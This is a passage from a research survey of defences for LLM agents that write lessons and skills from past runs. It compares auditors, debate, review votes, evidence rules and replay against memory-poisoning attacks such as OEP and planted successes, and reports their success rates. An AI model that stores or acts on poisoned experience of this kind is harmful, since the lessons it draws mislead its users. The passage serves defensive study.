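A language model can also audit the records for errors. Wang and colleagues had an auditor screen the inputs and memories from their mathematics test for harmful content, unsafe patterns, factual errors and faulty logic. The audit cut the success rates of four attacks from between 46% and 98% to below 15%. It was less effective against OEP, which uses cases that are plausible on their own, and cut that attack's success rate only from 59% to 40%. The comparison covered only agents under attack, so it doesn't show how often the auditor would reject sound experience.

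### Why checking records one by one misses a bad selection

Suppose a filter reads one record at a time and decides whether to keep it. In the accounting example, three runs for one client support fixed numbers, and eleven runs support formulas. If only the three reach the reflector, it will probably write that fixed numbers are best, but if all fourteen do, it has the evidence to limit that advice to that client.

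The three records are the same in both batches, so the filter has to treat them the same way. If it keeps them, the one-sided batch reaches the reflector unchanged. If it drops them, the agent loses its only evidence about the client whose viewer can't show formulas. The problem is the eleven missing records, not any fault in these three, and a filter that checks records one by one can't detect that others are missing.

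This would explain why the five defences left the rate for misleading selections between 64% and 70%. In the same benchmark, giving the reflector all nine available records had a much larger effect than any of the defences. A check on the selection needs information about what the program left out. Even a simple count might help, such as a note that fourteen runs involved totals and that the reflector is reading three of them. Pan and colleagues didn't test such a note.

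Wang and colleagues tested two defences that do more than inspect single records. In one, the agent searches for a wider range of cases before it writes a lesson. In the other, several agents question and debate the experience before anything enters memory. The table gives OEP's success rates with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 52.0% | 71.9% |
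| Wider search | 37.4% | 27.4% | 46.5% |
| Debate | 28.9% | 21.4% | 30.7% |

The wider search directly addresses the proportions by adding other cases to a batch of unusual ones, but more than half of the original effect remained in all three areas. Debate worked better. In mathematics, the intended rule entered memory 33% of the time with debate and 77% without it. It is unclear whether the debate itself helped or a single independent reviewer would have done as well.

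For tool use, some of the reduction may not be an improvement, because the debate may have led agents to skip an arguably sensible weather check.

### Changing the instructions for writing

Nakayashiki tested two changes to ReasoningBank's instructions, both meant to stop a reflector from drawing lessons from chance failures. The original instructions had led some models to abandon a reliable tool after one such failure.

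The first change adds a note telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The second replaces the separate instructions for successes and failures with one neutral instruction, which also lets the model report that nothing needs to change. Across eleven models, the agent chose the worse tool first in 11.6% of next runs with the original instructions, 7.5% with the added note and 3.1% with the neutral instruction. With an irrelevant memory the figure was 0.4%, so neither change fully removed the effect.

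The table covers the six models in which the original lesson had a clear effect.

| Model | Original instructions | Added note | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

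The neutral instruction clearly helped every model except Mistral Large 4. The added note clearly helped only DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. The neutral instruction differs from the original in both its wording and its option to change nothing, so the results don't show which of these made the difference.

These tests had no attacker, and every failure was a temporary error. Nakayashiki didn't test failures that reflect a real change, such as a tool that has stopped working for good. An instruction that makes it easier for a reflector to change nothing could also lead it to dismiss the first failure on a locked file, and so miss a useful lesson.

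Another approach is to state the counts. *REFER*, a study of opinion summaries, found that framing prompts around the frequency of each opinion made the summaries fairer. Fairness there depends largely on matching the mix of opinions in the source, which isn't the goal of a lesson. But a similar prompt might help a reflector distinguish "3 of 30 runs" from "3 of the 3 runs with a locked file". The second count is more useful for deciding what to write, and a program could supply it if the records include the type of file.

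### Reviewing a lesson before storing it

The review method of Zhu and colleagues, Execute-Distill-Verify, separates the model that writes a lesson from the models whose runs it describes.

1. Two different models each attempt the same task twice, without seeing one another's work.
2. A third model compares the four runs and proposes lessons, including when each one applies.
3. The first two models separately check every proposal against all four runs. They can reject a lesson as incorrect, unsupported, redundant or too general.
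4. A lesson enters memory only if both approve it.

On retail tasks, its stored lessons endorsed the agent's own mistakes less than half as often as those of the ReasoningBank variant that compares four runs. To measure the vote's own effect, Zhu and colleagues applied several selection rules to the same pool of proposed lessons, which people had labelled correct or incorrect. The table converts their percentages to counts per 100 proposals.

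| Rule | Correct lessons kept, of 80 | Incorrect lessons kept, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 80 | 20 |
| First reviewer only | 72 | 8 |
| Second reviewer only | 70 | 6 |
| Both must approve | 66 | 2 |
| Random choice of equal size | 54 | 14 |

The first reviewer alone removes twelve incorrect lessons and eight correct ones. Also requiring the second reviewer's approval removes about six more of each. The value of the second vote therefore depends on how much more harm a wrong lesson does than a missing one, and the vote is probably worthwhile for a rule about deleting files.

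The two reviewers' mistakes also seem to have been nearly independent. One approved 40% of the incorrect lessons and the other approved 32%. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve the same lesson 12.8% of the time (0.40 × 0.32), and they actually did so 12% of the time. This is less overlap than the strong correlations among model judges would suggest, but the result comes from one kind of task, and the number of lessons behind the percentages is unknown.

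The vote had a modest effect on task performance. With the full method, the agent completed 88.6% of the retail tasks, compared with 87.1% without the vote and 82.2% with no memory. Adding a similar vote to the ReasoningBank variant raised its score only from 86.0% to 86.4%. Most of the benefit apparently came from comparing runs and writing better lessons. These agents were tested on the same tasks the lessons came from. On new tasks, the full method averaged 85.1% across three areas, compared with 76.4% with no memory.

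None of this tests security. The reviewers read the same runs as the writer and don't repeat the task, so a convincing false record could mislead all three models.

*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts which evidence can change a skill. The system divides each run into subtasks, each with one goal and one main sign of success. It records whether the outcome was due to the skill, the agent's own exploration or the environment. Only a successful subtask that includes a reusable discovery can lead to a change. The system then merges subtasks that support the same discovery and edits a skill, creates a new one or, if the evidence is weak, does nothing.

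Failures remain available for diagnosis but are not enough on their own to justify a change. This safeguard would block a lesson based only on a chance failure. In the locked-file example, the agent could learn a rule from the three successes with a copy but not from the three failed direct edits. The safeguard offers less protection against planted successes, such as the ones that misled SkillClaw.

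Liu and colleagues tested SkillsVote with three OpenAI models on two coding benchmarks. It raised scores by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points over the same agents without skills. ReasoningBank's effect ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.1, and the effect of a simpler method that turns finished runs into skills ranged from a loss of 4.1 to a gain of 2.6. SkillsVote's gains were small but more consistent. They reflect the whole system, including a step that chooses skills before each task, so the evidence rules may account for only part of them.

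A stronger check is to try the lesson out. In *EVISKILL*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied edits proposed by Trace2Skill and reran the tasks that had prompted them. Some edits helped, but others made no difference or made the results worse. A reasonable-sounding lesson from a real run can therefore fail even on the task that prompted it.

EVISKILL links each proposed edit to the part of the run that supports it. The program restores the situation just before that part, and the agent continues from there with the edited skill. A language model compares the new attempt with the old one and accepts the edit, rejects it or sends it back for revision. Accepted edits go into a candidate skill, which replaces the current skill only if it scores higher on a separate set of tasks. Zhou and colleagues report better task performance than earlier methods on three benchmarks with six models.

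Replay tests whether an edit works, which can't be established by reading the records. It is less useful for finding steps that do nothing or rules that are too broad. The rule "Always make a copy first" would pass on every locked file, and the replay wouldn't show that ordinary files don't need to be copied. To catch an unnecessary or harmful step that leaves the finished file correct, the program would also have to try the task without that step and check for side effects.

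### What a demand for broad support costs

A rule that requires broad support also removes true lessons about rare conditions. Suppose a reflector reads runs from different, independent users and writes a lesson only if at least three runs support it. Suppose also that the lesson is true and that every run in which its condition comes up supports it. The table shows the chance that the lesson reaches that threshold.

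| How often the condition comes up | 30 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of runs | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 10% of runs | 59% | nearly 100% |
| 5% of runs | 19% | nearly 100% |
| 2% of runs | 2% | 94% |
| 1% of runs | 0.3% | 58% |

With thirty runs, the rule keeps nearly all lessons about common conditions and loses nearly all lessons about conditions that appear in 2% of runs. More runs solve much of the problem, but only if the agent carries its count from one batch to the next. Over 300 runs read in ten batches of thirty, a condition that appears in 2% of runs has a 94% chance of reaching three occurrences if the agent carries the count over, but only about a 20% chance if it restarts from zero with each batch.

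Carrying the count over also helps coincidences reach the threshold. To tell a coincidence from a real but rare condition, the agent needs a comparison, such as the result of editing locked files without a copy, or a replay.

Requiring evidence from three users also blocks lessons that apply to only one. In the accounting example, all the evidence for fixed numbers comes from one client and always will, because no other client has that viewer. A gate on a shared skill should reject the lesson however often that client's files fail, because a rule for everyone needs evidence from several clients. But the agent could still store the lesson in a memory that it reads only when it works for that client, and a rule stored there needs evidence from several separate runs with that client.

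Like a threshold, a final test on held-out tasks can exclude true lessons about rare situations. If 2% of tasks involve a locked file, a test set of thirty tasks has a 55% chance of including none. If it includes none, a true lesson about locked files can't raise the score, and EVISKILL requires a higher score before it changes the validated skill. Zhou and colleagues reduce this loss by replaying the edits from a rejected candidate one by one. Edits that still work stay in a provisional version of the skill, which the agent uses for further training. In their preliminary study, selected edits from rejected candidates improved performance on the tasks that had prompted them.

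Two studies come close to measuring the loss of correct lessons about rare conditions. Zhu and colleagues found that requiring unanimous approval discarded 18% of correct lessons, but they didn't report whether those lessons concerned rare conditions. Their reviewers judge each lesson on four runs of one task, so the method doesn't penalize a lesson for coming from a rare task. Jayaram and colleagues tested an IBM memory system without the guidelines that came from a single lesson, which amounts to a threshold of two. The stronger model then completed six fewer of the 168 tasks. Some of those guidelines may have described common situations that happened to produce only one lesson, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of losing rare lessons either.

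Storing a rare lesson is also less risky if the agent reads it only when it applies. Liu and colleagues found that, on the hard tasks in one of their benchmarks, an agent given its whole library of newly learned skills had average gains of 3.3 points and losses of 6.7. When a separate step first chose which skills the agent would read, gains and losses were both 6.0. With a library built from earlier tasks, the same step raised the gains from 11.3 to 15.3 points and cut the losses from 3.3 to 2.0.
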